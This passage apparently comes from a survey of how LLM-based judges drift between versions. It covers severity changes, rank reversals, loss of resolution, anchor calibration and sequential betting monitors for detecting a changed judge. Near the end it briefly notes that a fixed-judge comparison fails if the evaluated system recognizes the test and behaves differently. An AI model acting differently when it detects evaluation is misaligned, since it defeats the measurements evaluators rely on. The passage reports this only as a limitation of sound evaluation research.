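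Severity may also vary with the quality of the essay, in which case subtracting a fixed number would not correct it. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest. Much of that difference could be an artifact, because essays with very high human scores include some that the marker happened to score too high, and any second marker will tend to score those lower. To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one person's scores and compared the judges with the other person's. The judges still narrowed the gap between weak and strong essays on two of the four essay sets, but they did not on the third, and they widened it on the fourth.

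### What happens when a new version arrives

Sunkavalli's panel included five pairs of older and newer models. The table gives the change in the average score on the same Portuguese essays.

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
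| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes are significant at the 1 percent level in a test that randomly swaps the old and new labels. They don't all go in the same direction. Sonnet became more lenient with one release and much harsher with the next. All the models ran on Amazon's hosting platform, so some of the change could come from the serving software rather than the models themselves. During the study, the provider also cut off Sunkavalli's access to Sonnet 4. Routine rescoring of twelve fixed essays revealed this, although a refused request is much easier to notice than a small shift in scores.

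Before collecting data, Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which a new version changes severity but agrees with people about as well as before, so anyone tracking only agreement would miss the change. The prediction failed because weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that partly reflects severity, unlike correlation, changed detectably in four of the five cases.

Another prediction was that correcting for severity would change which judges agree best with people. After the correction, 16 pairs of judges swapped places in the ranking, but the largest reversal was only 0.029 on the kappa scale. Chance alone could produce reversals of up to 0.107, so the test could not rule out real effects smaller than that.

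Sunkavalli also leaves open whether judges are more prone than people to the halo effect, in which a marker who likes an essay overall raises its marks for grammar and argument alike. The planned comparison suggested that the judges showed a slightly larger halo effect than trained people, but a follow-up in which judges and people scored the same English essays for the same traits suggested the opposite.

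#### Accuracy can stay the same while verdicts change

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured judges' accuracy instead of their severity. On three of their four data sets, a judge reads two answers and picks the better one, and accuracy is how often its choice matches the human label. They compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model as judges.

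Only two of 18 comparisons between neighboring versions were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Both involved the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which raised accuracy from 0.463 to 0.617 on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs. No MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 0.022 on any data set.

The MiniMax releases still aren't interchangeable. Suppose a new version corrects 100 of the old version's mistakes on 1,000 pairs and makes 100 new ones. Its accuracy is the same, but 200 verdicts have changed. If the new mistakes favor one developer's answers, that developer's system will appear to have improved. Yang and colleagues call the general problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". When a result changes with the judge, we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the new judge is more capable, has different biases or produces output that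 the scoring program reads differently.

Their other tests suggest that biases persist in the more accurate judges. The latest MiniMax release changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A majority vote among repeated runs of one judge hardly helped, because the runs made the same mistakes. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy on LLMBar only from 0.463 to 0.482.

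Accuracy changed by as much as 0.317 when two judges debated, but Yang and colleagues do not attribute the change to the debate, because their program counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened.

### Three ways a replacement can go wrong

An average shift and an accuracy figure both hide what happened to individual items. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, propose a model that separates the possibilities. They write the score that a judge gives item x as

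s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b).

Here z(x) is a list of numbers for how well the item does on separate criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b is a constant, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a reported score. A new version of the judge can change b, w or g.

If only b changes, the origin of the scale has moved. Every item shifts in the same direction and the items keep their order, as with a balance that reads 0.05 mg high.

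If the weighting w changes, some items swap ranks. For example, the old judge might give soundness and novelty equal weight, while the new one gives soundness 0.75 and novelty 0.25.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

B used to score higher than A and now scores lower. A and C both used to score 6 and now have different scores, so an evaluator who has only the old scores cannot work out the new ones.

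If g becomes nearly flat, the judge loses resolution. It gives almost every item the same score, even if its written comments still distinguish between them.

Zhang and Yang prove when a conversion is possible. If the new weights are the old ones multiplied by a positive number c, a single rising curve turns every old score s into the new one:

h(s) = g_new(c × (g_old⁻¹(s) − b_old) + b_new).

To convert a score, the evaluator undoes the old judge's scale, removes its constant, and applies the new judge's constant and scale. If the proportions among the weights change and the items are varied enough, no single curve can convert the old scores to the new ones. The remedy therefore depends on the failure: calibration when only the origin has moved, rescoring when the order of the items has changed, and withholding the new judge when it has lost resolution.

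The criteria in z cannot be observed, so scores can indicate which kind of failure occurred but not which criterion gained weight. The model also assumes that both versions assess each criterion the same way and differ only in how they combine the assessments. This may often be untrue.

### Three pairs of judges on 348 research proposals

Zhang and Yang tested the model on 348 proposals derived from a collection by Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues had extracted the proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and left out the results. Forty-eight served as anchors: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The other 300 formed the pool, which represented the judge's real workload. The six judges were two adjacent versions each of Qwen, Google's Gemma and Mistral Small. Zhang and Yang ran them all themselves with fixed weights, so no provider could have altered them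 during the experiment.

Changes in severity in the table are in standard deviations of the scores. The last three columns compare the two versions on the pool.

| Pair | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Rank correlation | Top 30% replaced | Tied pairs, new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
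| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

Qwen's change is the closest to a moved origin. It became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation on both the anchors and the pool, and it was more lenient on weak, middling and strong proposals.

The average change in Gemma's scores does not show that the new version ranked the items differently. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the third of the pool that human reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the top third. It also separated clean anchors from flawed ones far better than the old version, and it followed the reviewers' soundness ratings most closely of the six judges. Replacing a judge can break a series of readings, as replacing a laboratory balance with a better one does, but the break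 does not mean that the new instrument is worse.

The new version of Mistral lost resolution, giving 93 percent of the pool the same score. Its comments remained specific to each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones. Changing the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, made no difference. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, but it remained at least 42 percent below the old version's.

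The figure of 59 percent for Mistral's top 30 percent should be treated with caution, because how much of the list appears to change depends on how ties are broken. Since 93 percent of the proposals share one score, at most 7 percent can score higher. A tie-breaking rule therefore has to fill at least 23 of every 30 places, which makes the list largely arbitrary.

#### How much is noise

A judge that runs with some randomness will also score the same items differently from one run to the next, so Zhang and Yang had every version score the pool twice. The rank correlation between the two passes was 0.68 to 0.82 for the Qwen and Gemma judges and the new Mistral, but 0.34 for the old Mistral, whose scores were therefore noisy even before it was replaced. For all three pairs, the correlation between versions was lower than the correlation between either version's own two passes. The margin was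 small for Qwen, at 0.61 between versions against 0.68 and 0.70 within them.

In the same comparison, turnover in the top 30 percent exceeds the noise from repeated scoring by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Adding the noise back gives totals of about 38, 52 and 34 percent, but the table lists 39 percent for Gemma and 59 percent for Mistral. The exact sizes are therefore uncertain, though every pair shows more turnover than repeated scoring does.

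#### Whether the new judge simply knows more

If a newer model scores a proposal differently because it has read more about the subject, giving both versions the same background should bring their scores together. Zhang and Yang attached identical lists of facts to the Qwen and Gemma proposals, and the gap narrowed by only 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval that includes zero. General facts that revealed nothing about the proposal had at least as much effect, so the small change probably came from the format of the prompt.

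The facts covered only about 5 percent of the weaknesses reviewers had identified, so the result is stronger evidence against missing background as the explanation than against missing expertise. In an exploratory analysis, lists of a proposal's specific weaknesses seemed to narrow the gap, but a preplanned replication with Mistral found no effect.

Another null result concerns developers who revise their work to suit a judge. Zhang and Yang had a model revise 40 proposals over six rounds using one judge's feedback. Scores rose by 0.30 standard deviations, and they found no sign that the gain was specific to that judge, though they could rule out only judge-specific gains above 0.26.

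#### Ranking items and ranking systems

Scores for single items are much less stable than averages over many. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) built tests for AI coding agents at Meta and checked two of them with graders from different model families. A Claude grader scored about 11.5 points higher than a GPT grader but ranked the agents identically. Zhang and Yang also compared judges from different families and found rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.56 on their proposals.

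The results are compatible, because each agent's score in the Meta study was an average over 105 or 150 tasks. Disagreements between two graders about individual tasks mostly cancel out if they favor no particular agent. A change of judge may therefore matter little to evaluators who only want to know which of a few systems is better. It matters more to those who use a judge to select individual items or to apply a fixed threshold. For this reason, Shahidi and colleagues keep the grader frozen with the benchmark, and recalibrate the pass threshold if the grader changes.

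### What human-scored anchors can repair

Sunkavalli tested a correction on the Portuguese essays that involves estimating a judge's average error from up to 100 human-scored anchors and subtracting it from the judge's other scores. Sunkavalli repeated the test on 200 random splits of the essays, each time checking the result on 400 essays that had not served as anchors. None of these correction tests was preregistered.

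| Correction | Typical error against human scores (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Subtract the average offset, 10 anchors | 167 |
| Subtract the average offset, 30 anchors | 162 |
| Subtract the average offset, 100 anchors | 160 |
| Fit a straight line, 100 anchors | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of scores, 100 anchors | 178 |

Ten anchors are enough for most of the improvement. The most flexible method does worse than simple subtraction because it also fits chance features of the particular anchors. No method gets the typical error below about 150 points.

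The reason is that the error has two parts, which combine as squares:

(typical error)² = (average offset)² + (scatter)².

Sonnet 4.6 has a typical error of 243 points and an offset of 189. Removing the whole offset leaves a scatter of √(243² − 189²), or about 153 points. Llama 3.3 has an error of 183 and an offset of 30, so the same correction leaves about 181. Anchors can bring a severe judge into line with a lenient one, but the judges still disagree with people about which essays are good.

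Some of that scatter comes from the human raters. In Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, and the reliability of their ratings was only 0.59, where 1 is perfect.

Averages over many essays are much easier to correct than single scores because the scatter largely cancels. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, its students' average score would have fallen by 133 points with no change in their writing. Scoring 100 anchors with each version reduces this false decline to 0.1 points on average, and to within 13 points of zero in 95 percent of cases.

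Decisions about individual students remain poor after calibration. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays, judged by the human scores. After calibration with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10 percent but now wrongly passed 16 percent, so about one essay in four still got the wrong result.

#### How many anchors it takes to notice a change

Detecting a new version takes fewer essays than correcting its scores, and it takes no human scores. The evaluator scores the same essays with both versions and tests whether the average difference is zero, using the anchors only as check standards. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli's test detected four of the five version changes at least 86 percent of the time. Detecting the smallest change, a 19-point change in Opus, took about 100 essays.

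The number of essays needed depends on how much the difference between versions varies from essay to essay. Suppose the standard deviation of that difference is 50 points. The average over 20 essays then has a standard error of 50/√20, or about 11 points, and a 19-point shift is hard to tell from chance. Over 100 essays the standard error falls to 5 points, and the shift is nearly four times as large. An evaluator therefore has to decide beforehand the smallest shift that matters. If the test runs continuously, each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm.

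#### Corrections that made things worse

Zhang and Yang had less success with anchors. They fitted a straight line from old scores to new ones on 24 anchors and applied it to other proposals. They had required this correction to remove at least two thirds of the average gap, but it did not do so for either Qwen or Gemma. Qwen's gap of 0.18 standard deviations became 0.20 in the opposite direction, and Gemma's grew from 0.06 to 0.74.

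For Gemma, the choice of anchors explains part of the failure. The old version had scored them all between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to determine the slope of a line. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, although it uses "anchor" to mean a model whose answers all the other models are compared against. The strongest of its 22 models made the worst anchor. It beat every other model on about 500 of 750 questions, so those questions were no help in comparing the others.

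When Zhang and Yang instead fitted the line on 80 proposals chosen at random from the pool, it met the two-thirds requirement in 77 percent of trials for Qwen but only 23 percent for Gemma. A straight line would be expected to fail for Gemma, because a line that shifts every score in the same direction cannot make some scores more lenient and others stricter.

Even a line fitted on the entire pool removed less than 8 percent of the variation in the gap across proposals. Zhang and Yang take this as evidence that calibration corrects the average but not individual scores. That is convincing for Gemma, whose gap on a given proposal was largely the same when they repeated the scoring (reliability 0.81). For Qwen the reliability was only 0.25, so most of the variation was noise, which no conversion could have removed.

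### How anchors can mislead

The anchors gave the right result for Qwen but overstated the shift for Gemma. They showed Gemma becoming 0.30 standard deviations stricter, compared with 0.11 on the pool, where the interval includes zero. The anchors understated the shift between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which Zhang and Yang tested later. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and 0.73 stricter on the pool. With the acceptance threshold set at 6 points, the two versions disagreed on 12.5 percent of proposals in the anchors and 33 percent in the pool.

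When a judge's shift depends on the quality of the item, the average shift depends on the mix of items. Gemma's shift, for example, was 0.80 stricter on weak proposals, 0.20 more lenient on middling ones and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. The average is 0.06 stricter for a set with equal numbers of each, but 0.24 stricter if half the set is weak and the rest is evenly divided. An evaluator who wants to know the average shift on a workload therefore needs anchors with the same mix of quality as that workload.

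Part of the GPT difference may come from how the shifts were scaled. Zhang and Yang divided each shift by the standard deviation of the scores in the same set. Anchors chosen to include clean and flawed examples tend to have more widely spread scores, so the same shift in points looks smaller. The disagreement about acceptance doesn't depend on this scaling, but it rises when many proposals score close to the threshold. The anchors were still a poor predictor of how many decisions would change.

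A different kind of task can also produce a different shift. Zhang and Yang had the same six open-weight models review 48 pieces of code, half with a planted bug. Qwen's shift nearly disappeared. Mistral became 0.79 standard deviations more lenient, but its scores were well spread, with no more than 31 percent at one value. Sunkavalli found that replacing five separate marks with one overall mark moved a judge's severity by as much as 0.79 standard deviations on the same essays. A laboratory has the same problem when it checks a balance with a steel weight and then weighs glass flasks. A good result on code therefore doesn't show that a judge is fit to score research proposals.

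### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang turn their three failure types into a test that an evaluator can run before a new judge goes into use. It takes about 200 calls to the models, using anchors from the same field as the workload and including known good and bad examples. The evaluator asks three questions in order:

1. Has the new judge lost resolution? If more than half of its scores are the same, or it barely separates the clean anchors from the flawed ones, withhold it.
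2. Has the order changed? If the two versions agree with each other less well than each agrees with itself, rescore the items with the new judge or keep the old one.
3. Has only the origin moved? If more than 10 percent of anchors cross the acceptance threshold, calibrate the old scores using the anchors.

The separation between clean and flawed anchors was a weak alarm. When Zhang and Yang randomly varied the anchor set, it detected the collapsed Mistral only 51 percent of the time. The share of identical scores was far over its limit.

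They set the thresholds after seeing most of the results for Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, so the independent test has to come from two later pairs. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its smaller V4 Flash. In both cases the new judge kept its resolution and the test recommended calibration. For the GPT pair, calibration reduced disagreement about which proposals in the pool to accept from 33 to 19 percent. It did not change which proposals made the top 30 percent, because a rising calibration curve preserves their order.

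The rule Zhang and Yang applied to these two pairs covered only resolution and acceptance. If it had also covered order, GPT would have failed, because the rank correlation between its two versions on the anchors was 0.85, slightly below each version's correlation with itself (0.89 and 0.92). Qwen, their best example of a moved origin, fails in the same way. Taken literally, the published test would require rescoring after almost any upgrade, so it probably needs a margin for differences this small.

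Rescoring may often be a better choice than calibration. Sunkavalli's 110,571 calls cost about $460, so rescoring 10,000 stored essays would cost around $40. Long records of an agent's work would cost more. However, rescoring requires the original answers, so calibration is the only option if an archive contains only scores.

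## Experiments that tell a changed judge from a changed system

The researchers in the studies above knew when they had replaced the judge, but an evaluator who uses a judge hosted by a provider often doesn't know when it has changed. Suppose a company has a language model score the answers of its customer-service assistant, and the average score falls from 0.80 to 0.72 in a week. The assistant may have become worse, or the provider may have updated the judge and made it harsher. If the company guesses wrong, it either withdraws a working assistant or leaves a faulty one in service.

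*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a way to tell a changed judge from a changed system, in which the judge rescores a few fixed answers, called anchors, throughout monitoring. Changes to the system can't affect the anchors' scores, so if those scores move, the judge has changed.

### Two monitors and three verdicts

Li's main monitor tracks the quality of the product's answers. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a random 30 percent of them to correct for the cheap judge's errors. The monitor keeps a separate record for each combination of topic and criterion, such as helpfulness in creative writing, because an overall average can hide a decline in one topic. When Li pooled the topics, the monitor never detected a mild decline confined to one of them. An alarm means there is strong evidence that the average score for at least one combination has fallen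 more than 0.05 below its starting level, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The second monitor tracks the strong judge. Before monitoring starts, the evaluator sets aside 200 human-scored answers as anchors. After every fifth answer from the product, the strong judge rescores one random anchor, and the evaluator compares the new score with the human score.

Li's rule turns the two alarms into a verdict:

- **None:** neither monitor raises an alarm.
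- **Judge:** the anchor monitor raises an alarm, and it does so before the main monitor or at most W answers after it.
- **System:** the main monitor raises an alarm, and the anchor monitor stays quiet for the next W answers.

The guard window, W, is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the product's scores, so the main monitor may react first. If the judge and the product both change, the intended verdict is "judge", since the main alarm is then based on scores the evaluator can no longer trust.

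### Betting that the judge has changed

Let y be the judge's score for an anchor and h the human score, both between 0 and 1. Li uses a rescaled gap,

g = (y − h + 1) / 2,

which is 0.5 when the two agree and lower when the judge is harsher than the human. Because of the division by two, a judge that becomes 0.14 harsher moves the gap by 0.07. The baseline q is the average gap over all the anchors at the start, so it already includes any severity the judge had then.

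The evaluator now makes a series of imaginary bets that the judge has become harsher. The starting wealth is 1, and each rescored anchor multiplies it by

1 + λ(q − g).

The number λ is the size of the bet. The evaluator chooses it from earlier gaps, before seeing the new score, and keeps it small enough that wealth can never become negative. A gap below the baseline increases the wealth, and a gap above it reduces the wealth. A second series of bets uses g − q instead and grows when the judge becomes more lenient. (Li's text lists the two directions the other way round, but this is what the formulas do.)

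With R scoring criteria there are 2R series of bets, and the alarm threshold is 2R/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. For five criteria and α = 0.1, the threshold is 10/0.1 = 100.

Suppose the baseline gap is 0.50 and the bet is 1. The judge then becomes 0.14 harsher, and every gap is now 0.43. Each anchor multiplies the wealth by 1 + (0.50 − 0.43) = 1.07, so the wealth passes the threshold of 100 at the 69th anchor. With one anchor for every five answers, the alarm comes 345 answers after the change.

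Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, which slows the growth. If the average gap has moved by δ and individual gaps have a standard deviation of σ, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about λδ − λ²(σ² + δ²)/2 per anchor. The best bet is therefore λ = δ/(σ² + δ²), which Li's program estimates from past gaps. With that bet, the number of anchors needed to reach 100 is roughly

n ≈ 2 × ln(100) × (σ² + δ²) / δ².

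With a standard deviation of 0.2, this gives about 84 anchors for a shift of 0.07 and about 310 for a shift of 0.035, so halving the shift nearly quadruples the wait.

### Why the evaluator can look at any time

If the judge has not changed, the expected gap for a randomly drawn anchor is q. The expected multiplier is then 1 for any bet, as in a fair game, so no rule for when to stop can raise average wealth above its starting value.

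If 1,000 evaluators with unchanged judges each stop betting when their wealth reaches 100, their average wealth is still at most 1, so together they hold at most 1,000. Nobody's wealth is negative, so at most ten of them can have reached 100. The chance that one series of bets ever reaches 100 is therefore at most 1 percent, even if the evaluator checks after every anchor for years. This is Ville's inequality. With ten series of bets, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10 percent.

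Ordinary significance tests don't have this property. A test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time it is run, so repeating it makes a false alarm more likely. Li ran a z-test on a moving window of recent gaps after every anchor, and it raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li calls this the industry's default practice but cites no evidence.

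Li also tried the Page–Hinkley method, an older technique that adds up deviations and raises an alarm when the sum grows too large. The table gives results for two data sets, HelpSteer2 (answers from AI assistants) and TL;DR (summaries of online posts).

| Method | False alarms (HelpSteer2 / TL;DR) | New model detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |
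| Repeated z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |

The z-test missed the change only in runs where it had already raised a false alarm. When it did detect the change, it was much faster than betting, with a typical delay of 130 answers for the new model on HelpSteer2, compared with 498 for betting. Some of the delay in Li's method comes from controlling false alarms.

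#### When the guarantee fails

The proof requires the unchanged judge's average gap to equal the baseline exactly. It does in Li's simulations, where the unchanged judge's scores come from a file, but a live judge can score the same answer differently each time. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2 percent of a judge's outcomes on individual prompts changed in a rerun with identical settings, though the two models it was comparing were close in quality, which makes reversals more likely.

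Random variation in the first scoring pass leaves a small error in the baseline, which the bets will eventually register as a change. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the error with 200 anchors is typically about 0.0035 on the gap scale. By the formula above, an error of that size would cause an alarm after about 150,000 answers. Averaging several scoring passes at the start reduces the error.

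Live traffic raises a more serious problem for the main monitor. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, applied a related betting method to forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and road traffic. In theory, about 7 of 135 runs on untampered data should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. On artificial data in random order, the same program raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. The real forecast errors depended on earlier ones, which made the bets unfair.

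Li's anchor monitor is better protected because the evaluator draws the anchors at random. The main monitor takes customers' requests as they arrive, and Li's simulated streams don't test how well it would work on them. Han and Qu recommend running any such monitor on data known to be unchanged before relying on its guarantee.

### What the monitors concluded

For each data set, Li collected scores for 1,498 items and assembled them into streams of 1,200, with any change taking effect after the 300th item. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strong judge. The 60 runs in each condition reuse the same scores in different orders, so 60 successes should not be counted as 60 independent tests of a judge change.

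In one test, Li made the judge artificially harsher by 0.25. To simulate a decline in the product, Li substituted creative-writing answers that the strong judge had scored low and the cheap judge had scored high. The table counts the verdicts in 60 runs of each condition on HelpSteer2, with a guard window of 50 answers.

| Anchors | Verdict | Nothing changed | Product got worse | Judge got harsher | Both |
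|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, one per 5 answers | Judge | 2 | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| 200, one per 5 answers | System | 0 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| 200, one per 5 answers | None | 58 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 50, one per 20 answers | Judge | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| 50, one per 20 answers | System | 0 | 40 | 48 | 50 |
| 50, one per 20 answers | None | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

With frequent anchors, all 60 judge changes were correctly identified. With sparse anchors, 48 were wrongly attributed to the system, because the main monitor raised its alarm about 300 answers before the anchors did. Sparse anchors can therefore be worse than none. A company without anchors knows that a falling score is ambiguous, but a company with sparse anchors may be confident that the system changed when the judge did.

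The table also shows that detecting a worse product was harder than detecting a changed judge. The main monitor missed 17 of 60 declines on HelpSteer2 but only 2 of 60 on TL;DR. In a wider test across topics, it detected almost no declines in mathematics answers.

#### A new model

Li next replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Li calls this a silent version update, although the new judge is also a smaller model. It was more lenient by 0.02 to 0.07 on every criterion except correctness, where it was very slightly harsher.

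| Anchors | How often | Detected on HelpSteer2 | Detected on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One per 20 answers | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | One per 8 answers | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | One per 5 answers | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Two of the 60 detections on HelpSteer2 were probably false alarms raised before the change. The comparison of methods excludes early alarms and gives 97 percent (58 of 60) for the same setting.

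Li's rule never attributed the new judge's effect to the system in these runs. As Li acknowledges, the design partly guarantees this, because the main monitor tests only for falling scores and a lenient judge raises them. However, a lenient judge can hide a real decline. If the product gets 0.05 worse while the judge becomes 0.05 more lenient, the average score does not change.

#### A stricter prompt

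The key test of attribution is to make the judge harsher. Li kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge but told it to penalize every error and "when torn between two adjacent scores always choose the lower". Scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of the five HelpSteer2 criteria and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR.

Longer guard windows produced fewer "system" verdicts. Over 120 HelpSteer2 runs, half of which also included a decline in the product, the verdict was "system" 29 times with a window of 50 answers, 18 times with 150 and 10 times with 300. The product had declined in seven of the ten runs that got this verdict with the 300-answer window, so in those seven the verdict was incomplete rather than wrong. On TL;DR, where the larger shift triggered the anchor alarm sooner, the counts for the same three windows were 5, 1 and 0.

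Widening the window caused no additional false alarms. It only makes the evaluator wait longer before blaming the product, which matters if the product is doing harm in the meantime.

A more sensitive main monitor makes wrong attributions more likely, because it also reacts faster to a harsher judge. With one anchor per five answers and a window of 50, the share of judge changes blamed on the system rose from 3 percent with Li's cheapest main monitor to 33 percent with the one that samples 30 percent of answers. An evaluator who makes the main monitor more sensitive therefore has to rescore anchors more often or wait longer.

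#### What it costs

According to Li, a score costs $0.000195 from the cheap judge and $0.00156 from the strong one. For 1,000 answers, the recommended setup costs about $0.98, made up of $0.20 for cheap scores, $0.47 for strong scores of the product and $0.31 for anchors. That is a little under two thirds of the $1.56 it would cost to have the strong judge score everything. A cheaper version costs about a fifth as much as full scoring but misses most declines in the product. These figures exclude the cost of having people label the anchors.

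### How often to rescore, and how many anchors to keep

Li spaces the anchors by the number of answers scored, not by time. This resembles the "in-use" method of ILAC and OIML, which counts an instrument's hours of operation. But a thermocouple wears out with use, while a judge changes when its provider or user alters something, however many answers it has scored.

Spacing by use limits how many answers a changed judge can score before anyone notices, but it suits some products poorly. With a delay of about 500 answers, a product that gives 100 answers a day would take five days to detect the change. One that gives 100,000 a day would detect it in about seven minutes, but would need 20,000 anchor scores a day when a few hundred would probably be enough.

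A simpler design, which Li did not test, would rescore all 200 anchors as soon as the main monitor raises an alarm. That costs about $0.31 and mostly removes the race between the monitors, since the evaluator learns within minutes whether the judge has changed. The evaluator would still need to rescore the anchors regularly to catch a judge that has become more lenient, but could do this daily.

#### The number of anchors

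Li argues that a larger anchor set speeds up detection, but the comparison above changed both the size of the set and the anchor rate. The evidence for a higher rate is clearer. When Li kept 200 anchors and changed only the rate, the typical delay after the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2 fell from 830 answers at one anchor per 20 to 430 at one per 5. A larger set mainly helps by representing the workload better, which brings the average shift on the anchors closer to that on the product's answers.

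The length of the stable period before a change probably also affects how quickly the program detects it. In Li's streams, only 60 anchors came before each change. If the program sets its bets from the average of all past gaps, a long stable period will make it slow to respond. For a shift of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a rough calculation gives a delay of about 125 anchors after 60 stable ones, but about 455 after 2,000. The evaluator can restart the bets periodically, but each restart adds another false-alarm chance of up to 10 percent.

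#### Whether the anchors need human labels

Detecting a changed judge does not strictly require human labels. The average gap is the judge's average score minus the average human score, and the human average never changes. For this purpose the anchors serve only as check standards. The evaluator could compare each new score with the judge's own earlier score for the same anchor, which would usually match more closely and leave less noise.

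Sunkavalli's 20-essay test for version changes used this kind of comparison, but once per change instead of continuously. Tracking the judge's agreement with human scores worked less well. With 20 essays, it detected the largest change 77 percent of the time, and it did not show whether the judge had become harsher or more lenient.

The evaluator needs labels to learn which version is closer to human opinion, or to correct the scores. Correction can also use many more anchors. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a simple linear correction with a neural network that reshapes the whole distribution of scores. The linear method gave the better distribution with 100 labeled anchors, and the network was better on every measure with 1,500.

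#### How the choice of anchors can imitate drift

Exam organisations have long rescored old answers to check whether their markers' scoring has changed, a practice they call trend scoring. They often choose equal numbers of answers from each score level so that rare scores are well represented. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) uses simulations to show that sampling this way can produce many false findings of drift.

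In an extreme case, markers give every essay a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 2 with probability 0.2, regardless of quality. An examiner picks 50 essays that got a 1 and 50 that got a 2, so their average score is 1.5. When markers with the same habits rescore them, the average is about 1.2. The examiner selected too many essays with lucky first scores, which makes the markers seem to have become harsher.

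False alarms stayed under control when the selected answers had the same mix of scores as the full set. For other selections, Donoghue and Sgammato tested a correction that compares the new scores with a second set of scores that markers gave on the first occasion. Its false-alarm rate averaged about 2 percent or less. An evaluator who picks anchors by a judge's scores can avoid the problem similarly, by having the judge score the anchors again and using the second scores as the baseline.

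### Checking or fixing the judge directly

Nobody appears to have repeated Li's experiments independently. *EPC* (2026), a protocol for measuring how AI agents adapt to their evaluators, cites the method but does not test it. Other researchers have approached the same problem by looking for changes in the model behind the judge, without using the judge's scores.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that requests a single token from a hosted model and records the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens. If the probabilities move well outside their usual range, the model has probably changed. The researchers checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They estimate the token cost at $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods.

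This is far cheaper than rescoring anchors, but it works only if the provider reveals token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses services that users can test only by sending requests. Either kind of test can show that the model has changed, but a provider might alter a model without affecting its scores, so an evaluator would still need anchors to check whether the scores have changed.

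*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses bets like Li's to compare a model's behavior before and after a possible change, but it allows for small differences. Li's anchor monitor would also benefit from a tolerance, because given enough time it will raise an alarm over a shift too small to affect any decision.

The simplest remedy is never to change the judge, which is possible if evaluators can run it on their own computers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed judge to compare two versions of a system. The judge need not be accurate, because errors that affect both versions equally cancel out, like the constant offset of a balance. The comparison fails if the judge cannot detect the system's new behavior, or if the system recognizes the test and behaves differently.

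### Changes the anchors do not reveal

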